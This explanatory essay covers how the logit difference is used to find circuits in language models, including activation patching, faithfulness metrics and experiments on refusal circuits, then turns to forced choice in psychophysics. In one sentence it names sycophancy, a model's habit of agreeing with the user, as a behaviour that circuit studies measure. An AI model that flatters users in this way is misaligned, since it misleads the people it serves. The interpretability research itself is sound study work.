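# Does measuring by logit difference distort what circuits tell us about safety behaviour?

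## What is a logit difference, and how is it used to find a circuit?

The logit difference measures how far a language model scores one possible next word above another. Given some text, the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a raw number, called a logit, and a word with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The logit difference is the first word's logit minus the second's.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks' behaviour through their internal computations, use the logit difference to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. To find one, they copy parts of the model's internal state from one run into another and measure how much the logit difference changes.

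Researchers developed the method on sentences with one correct next word and one plausible wrong one. They now also apply it to refusal and flattery, where it is much less clear that comparing two words is enough, because a model can refuse a request in hundreds of ways.

### From tokens to logits

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $x_i$ for the logit of token $i$,

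$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so no probability changes. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out, and a logit of 12 means nothing until one knows the others. Differences escape the problem. Dividing $p_i$ by $p_j$ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

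$$x_i - x_j = \log\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

A logit difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely. At 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely as the second, and at 3 it is about 20 times as likely.

The logit difference between two tokens doesn't depend on the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary, because the softmax sum that includes them cancels. Two tokens with probabilities of 40% and 2% have the same logit difference as two with 0.4% and 0.02%, although in the second case the model will almost certainly produce neither token.

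*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave circuit researchers their working description of the transformer, the architecture behind these language models. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The components of each layer are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier components.

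At the end the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix that holds one vector $w_i$ for each token. The logit of token $i$ is the dot product of $w_i$ with the final stream, which makes the logit difference

$$x_i - x_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot\sum_c r_c = \sum_c (w_i - w_j)\cdot r_c$$

where $r_c$ is what component $c$ added. In other words, the logit difference is the residual stream's projection onto one fixed direction, a point that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives as the motive for using it. Each component's direct share is a number, and the shares add up. (A rescaling step called layer norm sits just before the unembedding, so the addition is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.)

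### What a circuit claim amounts to

In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", since John is the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference between the correct name and the other name was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

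The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. In a sentence with exactly this probability and the average logit difference, "John" would have a probability of about 1.4%, and about half the probability would be on tokens that are neither name. This isn't a problem for this task, because the researchers wanted to know how the model picks between the names, which the logit difference isolates.

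They traced the choice to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name, such as "John", has appeared twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name. A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. They claim that these heads cause most of the model's preference for the remaining name, and that scrambling the other heads changes the result little.

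The score defines what counts as "the result". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define a task for circuit research as pairs of inputs together with a metric. On that definition, a behaviour has a circuit only relative to a particular metric and particular prompts.

### Activation patching on one sentence

Activation patching is the basic experiment. Take the version of the sentence that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use for their demonstration:

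- Clean prompt: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to"
- Corrupted prompt: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to"

One word differs, and the right answer flips from "Mary" to "John". The score is Logit(Mary) − Logit(John) in every run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs:

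1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run swings back towards "Mary", the component carries information that matters for the choice. To put different components on one scale, researchers divide by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

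$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_\text{patched} - \text{LD}_\text{corrupted}}{\text{LD}_\text{clean} - \text{LD}_\text{corrupted}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit(Mary) | Logit(John) | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
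| Clean | 16.0 | 13.0 | +3.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 12.5 | 15.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 15.0 | 13.5 | +1.5 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 14.5 | 17.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head C patched | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1.0 | 0.33 |

Patching head A alone closes three quarters of the gap, so it looks like a name mover. A researcher repeats the third run for every head, or for every layer and position, and maps the effects.

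The choice of corrupted prompt limits which components patching can find, whatever score is used. Both prompts above are in English, mention two people, and should be completed with a name. A component that handles only those shared facts has the same activation in both runs, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that detect that the answer should be a country. Replacing all the names in the indirect-object sentence with unrelated ones ("Alice and Bob", then "Charlie") changes more of the activations, so patching finds more of the components involved.

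### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The experiment above restores a behaviour by putting clean activations into a corrupted run. One can also put corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the model needs that component to produce it.

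If the output requires two heads to work together, restoring either one alone doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted, but breaking either one ruins it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and breaking one has no visible effect because the other compensates.

Real models contain the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing that job before took it over. Anyone who had only knocked out heads would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

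### Edge attribution, the fast approximation

Patching every connection one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections ("edges") between components, and larger models have far more. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from a couple of runs. For each edge, it multiplies the change in activation between the two prompts by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. If the slope is flat at the clean prompt, an important edge gets an estimate near zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points (they used five) on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes flat slopes as the known failure of plain EAP. Both methods still only approximate patching. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of refusal circuits, cautions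 that a component's estimated effect can even have the wrong sign. On the indirect-object task, scored by logit difference, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from true patching soon passed 80%.

### Scoring a whole circuit

Once the edges have scores, the researcher keeps the strongest ones and tests the resulting circuit $C$ as a unit. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, write the two usual tests side by side, with $m$ for whichever score is in use:

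$$F(C) = \frac{m(C\text{ only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

$$N(C) = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(C\text{ ablated})}{G}$$

where $G$ is the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, the same quantity that $F$ has under the line.

$F$, or faithfulness, is the share of the gap that remains when the circuit keeps its clean activations and everything else gets corrupted ones. $N$ is the share that disappears when the circuit is corrupted and the rest stays clean. With the invented numbers above, a circuit that gives a difference of +2.4 on its own has $F$ = 5.4/6 = 90%. If corrupting it lowers the whole model's difference to −1.8, then $N$ = 4.8/6 = 80%. A low $N$ with a high $F$ suggests that the model has a second route to the same answer outside the circuit.

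Hanna and colleagues counted a circuit as faithful if it scored 85% or more. Mechanistic Validity's *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery*, an entry in an online catalogue of tests for circuits, calls recovery of the logit difference the most widely reported faithfulness metric. It defines recovery as the circuit's difference divided by the full model's, with no corrupted baseline. By this definition, the same invented circuit scores 2.4/3, or 80%, and fails the threshold it passed under the earlier one. Wang and colleagues calculated their well-known 87% this way (a shortfall of 0.46 out of 3.56). Leaving out the baseline probably makes little difference in their case, because they corrupted with three unrelated names, which should leave the baseline near zero.

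High faithfulness is limited evidence for a circuit, because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. Removing heads at random revealed no serious problem, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09 logits, most of the original logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit.

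GPT-2 small also has two heads that lower the correct name's logit relative to the other name's. If a researcher leaves such heads out, the circuit can score above 100%, which looks like success but results from the omission. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

### Why researchers subtract

All of these formulas would also work if $m$ were the probability of "Mary", its logarithm, or whether "Mary" ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, since each takes almost no compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree, and their reasons involve the residual stream.

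Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so its natural effect is to add a fixed amount to the logit difference. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", whatever the rest of the model is doing. The head's effect on probability depends on the starting point. By Heimersheim and Nanda's figures, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The effect on log probability depends less on the starting point, but it flattens out once the right answer is already the top guess.

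The logit difference also shows when a patch moves the model only part of the way towards a different answer. A model's answer usually comes from many components, none of them decisive. Accuracy does not change until a patch flips the answer, so the last component patched appears responsible for the whole effect. This makes accuracy a poor metric for a first search through a model, and a continuous score avoids the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that accuracy suits a final check of a finished circuit, since people ultimately care whether the model gets the answer right. Zhang and Nanda add that probability cannot fall below zero, so a search that uses it can miss heads that work against the right answer.

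Researchers choose the two tokens so that any equal change to both logits cancels out. Head B in the table raises "Mary" and "John" by two logits each, perhaps to signal that a name comes next. Patching it may well raise the probability of "Mary", but the logit difference stays at −3.0, so the head's measured effect is exactly zero. Zhang and Nanda consider a head that boosts all names in this way, and argue that it is important to the model but does not belong in the indirect-object circuit.

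The argument holds for the indirect-object task because the researchers had decided in advance to study which name the model picks, given that it picks a name. Someone studying why the model writes a name at all would need head B, but would never find it with this score. So the cancelling is harmless only if whatever raises or lowers both tokens' logits equally is not part of the behaviour under study.

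Heimersheim and Nanda also admit a flaw in the metric. The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit went up or because the wrong answer's went down, and the corrupted run starts out favouring the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model pushes its output towards uniform, which lowers the leading answer most and so raises the difference as if the patch had helped restore the right answer. In the table, patching head C leaves the "Mary" logit unchanged and lowers the "John" logit by two, yet the head is still credited with a third of the gap. They suggest looking at the two logits separately.

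### From names to refusals

Tasks with a natural pair of answers are still popular for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the indirect-object task partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score. Hanna and colleagues' six tasks were mostly of this kind, including capitals and countries and verb agreement, but one involved social behaviour. It measured gender bias as Logit(she) − Logit(he) after "The nurse said that". Both pronouns are natural continuations of that phrase, so the logit difference suits this task fairly well too.

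Refusal has no such pair of tokens, so researchers had to choose one. *Refusal mechanisms initial experiments with Llama 2 7b chat*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defined a refusal score as Logit(Sorry) − Logit(Sure) at the last position of the prompt. The experimenters wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a …", with objects such as a bomb or a pie, and patched activations from harmful runs into harmless ones. The score cleanly separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and patching led the experimenters to six attention heads.

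The texts that the patched model wrote fit the score less well. A typical refusal to explain how to make a pie opened with "I cannot fulfill your request", which begins with neither "Sorry" nor "Sure". With only the six heads patched, the model said it was happy to help and then declined to supply recipes with harmful or illegal ingredients. It refused plainly only when the heads' output was doubled. The score had still identified heads that affect refusal, so a poorly matched pair of tokens can evidently be good enough to find some of them. The model was also free to write anything, and only the measure reduced its response to a choice between two words.

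Later work extended the comparison beyond a pair of tokens. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in the residual stream that governs refusal in each of 13 chat models. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use that paper's refusal log-odds to measure refusal in a single forward pass. The log-odds compare the total probability of a group of refusal-opening tokens with that of all other tokens.

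In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) extended the logit difference to whole answers, noting that earlier circuit discovery worked on single-token tasks. They studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state to make it refuse or comply. At each position in the steered answer, they gave the steered and unsteered models the same preceding text and took the logit difference between the two models' top next tokens. They skipped positions where the top tokens matched and averaged over the rest. This avoids guessing an opening word, but it still compares only two tokens at each position. In three models, between 8% and 11% of the edges recovered 85% of the steering effect on this score.

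Later papers study other behaviours. *CircuitSteer* (2026) measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by the probability of one sycophantic answer token. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the logit difference between a wrong token and a chosen alternative to trace models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, who study both sycophancy and refusal, compare the average log-probabilities of two stored answers. They also keep the 85% faithfulness threshold that Hanna and colleagues set for circuits in GPT-2 small on tasks like verb agreement.

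## How much does the choice of score change the circuit that is found?

On tasks with one right answer, changing the score usually adds or removes a few components from the circuit, and it sometimes changes where a computation appears to happen. The way researchers disable the rest of the model, and the prompts they use to do it, can change the circuit just as much.

Most of these comparisons involve probability, the logit difference and KL divergence, which measures how much the whole next-token distribution has changed. The logit difference performed well in the first systematic comparison.

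### Heads that work against the right answer

Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small one attention head at a time on 500 indirect-object prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, and they checked the detections against 13 heads from the main groups in Wang and colleagues' circuit. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping one name for the other, they detected seven of the 13 heads using logit difference and six using probability.

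Scoring by probability did not detect head 11.10 (head 10 of layer 11), one of the two "negative" heads that lower the correct name's logit. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The threshold for a negative head was −0.027, which is two standard deviations (0.015 each) below the mean effect across heads (0.003). A head therefore had to remove about 90% of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it removed nearly three quarters.

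Zhang and Nanda then varied how far the probability could fall. When they added random noise to the repeated name instead of swapping it, the correct name had a probability of 0.13, and measuring by probability now detected both negative heads. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the correct name had a probability of 0.0005, and measuring by probability detected neither head, while the logit difference, which has no lower bound, still detected both.

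This is good evidence for the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend. But it mainly supports choosing the logit difference over probability, because KL divergence also detected both negative heads in the name-swap experiment.

How a search uses the logit difference also affects whether it finds negative heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the model's output and works backwards, deleting every connection whose removal worsens the score by less than a chosen threshold. If the goal is a high logit difference, removing a negative head improves the score, so ACDC always deletes it and never recovered the negative heads at any threshold. With KL divergence, any departure from the original model's output worsens the score. ACDC then did recover the negative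 heads, but only at a very low threshold, where it also kept several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

Zhang and Nanda avoided this problem because they looked for large effects in either direction. A search that maximises the logit difference can also find circuits whose logit difference is larger than the whole model's. Conmy and colleagues found small circuits with logit differences above 15 on the indirect-object task, where the whole model's was 4.11. Such a circuit gives the right name a much larger advantage over the wrong one than the model does, so it describes the model poorly.

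### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

The score can also change where a computation seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL, a larger model, 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". At each token position, they restored the clean MLP outputs in five adjacent layers at a time. They then summed the effects over all layers and compared the totals for the subject's last token and its middle tokens.

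The last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when scored by probability, but 1.22 times when scored by logit difference. Meng and colleagues had used probability in earlier work proposing that models look up facts at the last subject token. The logit difference gives that idea much weaker support.

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens now mattered more by logit difference. Part of the gap between the scores probably arises because the same change in a logit can change the probability by a lot or a little, depending on where it starts. The experiment is evidence that the choice of score matters, but it can't show which ratio is closer to the truth, because nobody knows independently where the model recalls these facts.

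When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name in the last clause, no combination of score and corruption method recovered the whole indirect-object circuit. The worst gap was in the name movers, which copy the answer to the output. The logit difference found only one of the three. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, almost every combination found all three name movers, which changing the score had not done.

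### One circuit, many percentages

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept that score but changed the ablation, the method of disabling everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs at each token position with averages for that position over prompts with unrelated names.

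Miller and colleagues found that:

- ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the percentage substantially;
- using activations from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered it;
- ignoring token positions, so that a head was either in the circuit everywhere or nowhere, lowered it too.

Some combinations gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which used specific connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. The result also depended on the order of the names in the prompt, and it rose as more prompts were averaged. Miller and colleagues comment that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit if they had seen these numbers, and might have included different connections.

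The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided, but one could instead divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. The two methods can give very different results, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Prompt (invented numbers) | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 3.60 | 90% |
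| B | 3.00 | 2.40 | 80% |
| C | 5.00 | 4.50 | 90% |
| D | 0.01 | 1.00 | 10,000% |

Dividing the averages gives 11.50/12.01, or 96%, while averaging the percentages gives 2,565%. On prompt D the full model gives the two names almost equal logits, so the denominator is close to zero, and a circuit that is off by one logit appears to be off by a factor of 100. If the full model's difference on prompt D were −0.01 instead of +0.01, the average percentage would be −2,435%, but the ratio of averages would still be 96%. Miller and colleagues saw this effect in real data, with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts.

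Dividing the averages is safer, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the full model's difference is 3 on every prompt, and the circuit gives 5 on half of them and 1 on the other half. The ratio of averages is 100%, although the circuit is wrong by two logits on every prompt. The indirect-object circuit behaves somewhat like this. The middle half of its per-prompt scores spans as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they want researchers to report the worst case too.

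This matters for refusal because a per-prompt percentage is least stable on prompts where the model is nearly undecided, and those are the borderline requests.

### A 25-fold gap in Pythia 1B

Scores also appear to disagree widely in a more recent paper, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026). Xu grouped heads that tend to be active on the same inputs, set each group's output to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. Xu measured the damage in three ways: the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability), accuracy, and the raw logit of the correct token.

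For nine early heads in Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the results on ordinary text were:

| Score | Before | After | Distance from random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 | 1.95 standard deviations |
| Accuracy | 27.9% | 21.1% | 9.9 standard deviations |
| Correct token's logit | 12.19 | 9.19 | 52.5 standard deviations |

The heads look barely important when measured by loss, but they are among the most important in the study when measured by raw logit. Xu calls this a 25-fold divergence and attributes it to redundancy. On this reading, the heads make a real contribution, but later layers rebuild enough of it to keep the loss steady.

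There is a simpler explanation for most of the gap. The loss can be written as

$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_j e^{x_j} - x_\text{correct}$$

The correct token's logit fell by 3.00 on average, but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop in the correct token's logit was therefore part of a general drop in the logits, which changes no probabilities. A score that uses a single logit is affected by this kind of shift. The fall in accuracy shows that the heads matter on some inputs, but the figure of 52.5 adds little to that.

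In Xu's results for OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, removing ten heads lowered the correct token's logit by 4.88 and raised the loss by 1.44. By the same calculation, about 3.4 of the logit drop was general. In a third model, on one group of inputs, removing heads lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52 but also lowered the loss by 0.65, so the heads appear helpful when scored by logit and harmful when scored by loss.

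The standard deviations are also easy to misread, because each comes from only five random groups. In one OLMo test the loss rose by 1.85, which was 1.8 standard deviations from the random groups. In another it rose by 1.44, which was 36 standard deviations away because those five groups happened to give very similar results. A 25-fold gap between two such numbers therefore doesn't mean that one effect is 25 times larger. Xu acknowledges that the figure of 36 reflects the tight controls as much as the size of the effect, and presents the divergence between scores as an observation that needs more study.

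Xu recommends the raw logit as the main indicator. Subtracting a second logit first seems better, because it would cancel any uniform drop, but Xu did not report a logit difference. Subtraction may not cancel a uniform shift when it involves more than two tokens. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the logit difference for verb agreement as the summed logits of all singular verbs minus those of all plural verbs. A uniform shift cancels from this difference only if the two lists are equally long.

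### Different connections, same behaviour

Two scores may produce different circuits even when the underlying mechanism is the same, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the score and the task fixed and varied only the input words. The model had to copy a token, so that after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" it should produce "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They then ran ACDC with KL divergence three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

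Circuits for rarer tokens were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. This suggests some specialisation, but repeated runs on the *same* band also produced very different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs for a band. Even so, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test data as on its own.

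Makou and colleagues also added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core that all bands shared. These supposedly specialised connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same method detected the difference. So the negative result is probably not due to an insensitive test, although they did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components.

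We need to know how much circuits differ when the same score is used twice before we can treat a difference between two scores' circuits as meaningful. Few of the older comparisons provide this baseline.

Changing the structure of the prompt is riskier than changing the words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested indirect-object circuits on variants of the task, keeping 5% of GPT-2's connections each time. A circuit found on two-person prompts had a faithfulness of −0.62 on three-person prompts, but it was already poor on its own two-person prompts, at 0.07. A circuit found on prompts with filler did better on the two-person prompts, at 0.33, so at this size the search evidently doesn't find the best circuit for the prompts it is given.

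The choice of test can hide such failures. Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the connections that the search selected, with a looser one, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. They describe the looser test as standard in most circuit studies. For the core shared by all bands, it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect under the looser test, even when the score used is the same.

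### Is it the score or the ablation?

Conmy and colleagues varied the two separately. They took Wang and colleagues' circuit as the reference and measured how well three search methods ranked its connections above all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The methods were ACDC; Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep; and Head Importance Score for Pruning, which estimates each component's effect from the slope of the score. They replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt or with zeros.

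| Search method | Corrupted prompt, KL | Corrupted prompt, logit difference | Zeros, KL | Zeros, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.486 | 0.393 |
| Head Importance Score | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.792 | 0.836 |

The effect of the score depends on the search method. For ACDC, switching from KL divergence to the logit difference lowers performance by 0.28, and switching the ablation from a corrupted prompt to zeros lowers it by 0.33. For Subnetwork Probing, the ablation matters much more than the score. The third method does slightly better with the logit difference, and the choice of ablation barely affects it.

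The table also qualifies the good result for the logit difference in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. Wang and colleagues found the reference circuit with the logit difference, yet two of the three methods recover it better with KL divergence. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference to measure what one head does, while ACDC and Subnetwork Probing use it as a target and can select a circuit whose logit difference is larger than the full model's.

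*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares faithfulness scores on the same circuits with the same ablation. It examines how often a score ranks the circuit that reproduces the behaviour less well above the better one. KL divergence, the logit difference and the probability difference all produced such errors. The error rate also depended on the ablation. With KL divergence, for pairs of candidate circuits in pretrained models, it was 18% when the ablation used activations from other prompts, 28% with averages and 41% with zeros.

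Makou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In Pythia 410M, adding one band's own connections to the shared core raised accuracy on that band by 45 percentage points when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, by 36 points when they used averages, and by 0.1 points when they used zeros. Using zeros damaged the larger models so badly that there was little accuracy left to improve.

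The ablation has this much influence because it partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit but searched with activations from other prompts, so their algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

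They apply the same reasoning to the indirect-object task. They advise ablating with zeros to find the mechanism that makes the model write a name at all, and with averages to find the one that determines which name, given that a name is coming. But ablating with zeros is not enough to find the first mechanism if the score is the logit difference between the two names, because the effect of a head that raises both equally still cancels out, so the score has to change too.

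*Beyond Patching* does without the corrupted prompt and instead ranks components by the slopes they share across paraphrases of the same prompt. On GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads for the indirect-object task all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, a result that matched EAP-IG's. But the slopes are of a logit or probability difference, so the method still requires choosing a score.

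Some findings hold under all of these choices. With every combination of score and corruption they tried, Zhang and Nanda detected at least two of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. In all but the smallest of Makou and colleagues' models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits. So it is reasonable to say that a model relies on certain heads for a task. The exact list of connections and the percentage recovered are much less reliable, and they mean little unless the researcher also states the score, the ablation and the prompts.

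## What did psychophysics learn from making people choose between two answers?

Psychophysics studies how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Since the 1850s, its experimenters have argued about whether to let people say that they can't tell two stimuli apart. Most eventually decided not to and adopted forced choice, in which a person must pick one of the offered answers.

Forced choice showed that people can often tell stimuli apart even when they feel they are guessing. It also removed one source of bias, which is that some people say "yes" more readily than others. But people still favour one answer for reasons unrelated to what they perceive, and their answers don't show how often they were undecided.

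### What a threshold experiment measures

Suppose a person lifts a 100-gram weight, then a second weight, and says which is heavier. The experimenter repeats this hundreds of times, with second weights between 90 and 110 grams. As the second weight increases, the share of trials on which the person calls it heavier rises from near 0% to near 100%. A graph of that share against the second weight is called a psychometric function.

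Researchers usually take two numbers from the graph. One is the 50% point, where the second weight supposedly feels as heavy as the first. The other is the difference threshold, which is the distance from there to the 75% point. If the graph reaches 50% at 100 grams and 75% at 104 grams, the threshold is 4 grams.

This threshold is a convention, since nothing special happens at 75%. Nineteenth-century psychologists instead thought of a threshold as the smallest perceptible difference, below which people couldn't distinguish two stimuli at all.

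Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, began his weight-lifting experiments in 1855. At first he required an answer of "heavier" or "lighter" on every trial. According to *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019), he later discarded all of those experiments and accepted undecided answers from then on. He still wanted a count of right and wrong answers, so he scored each undecided answer as half right and half wrong.

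Fechner also found that the results depended on which weight came first, so two identical weights could consistently seem different. He could not explain this "constant error", but devised a way to average it out.

### Peirce and Jastrow insist on an answer

In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, presented in 1884, Peirce and Jastrow tested whether a smallest perceptible difference exists. They reasoned that if it does, people who have to judge an even smaller difference should be wrong as often as right.

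The experimenters were also the subjects. A post-office scale loaded with a kilogram pressed on the subject's fingertip with a quarter of that weight. The pressure then either rose slightly and fell again, or fell and then rose. The experimenter chose the order by the colour of the next card in a shuffled pack. The subject sat behind a screen and had to say which order it was. He also rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no preference and "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

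| Subject | Change in the kilogram | Trials | Share at confidence 0 | Right at confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15–60 g | 1,125 | 63% | 62% |
| Jastrow | 15–60 g | 1,975 | 57% | 70% |
| Jastrow | 5–20 g | 1,675 | 93% | 67% |

Peirce and Jastrow did well above chance even on trials where they saw no reason to prefer either answer. The number of errors changed with the size of the difference roughly as a normal curve predicts, and they found no sign of a threshold below which accuracy dropped to chance. They concluded that the idea of a smallest perceptible difference was a "false notion". They also found that their average confidence was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the odds of being right.

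These results are a strong argument for forcing an answer, because Fechner's rule would have discarded information. Peirce was right on 793 of his 1,125 trials, or 70%. If he had said "equal" whenever his confidence was 0 and scored those answers by Fechner's rule, his total would have been 710, or 63%.

The experiment had only two subjects, who were also the experimenters. The paper reports that Jastrow had unconsciously begun to count the two kinds of trial in each set and answer accordingly, so his answers did not depend on pressure alone.

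### Sensitivity and criterion

Fechner's "undecided" answer remained in use well into the twentieth century. Psychologists dropped it when they adopted signal detection theory, which engineers had developed in the early 1950s. According to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022), Green and Swets's 1966 book was one of the first major applications of the theory to psychophysics.

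In a typical early experiment, a listener hears noise that sometimes contains a faint tone and says whether the tone was there. The number of "yes" answers depends on how well the listener hears the tone and on how much evidence they want before saying "yes". In signal detection theory, the first is the listener's sensitivity and the second is their criterion.

The theory treats the evidence on each trial as a single number that varies randomly. Without the tone its average is 0, and with the tone its average is $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). In both cases its standard deviation is 1. The listener says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. For two imaginary listeners with a $d'$ of 1, the theory predicts:

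| Listener | Criterion | "Yes" when the tone is there | "Yes" when it isn't | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
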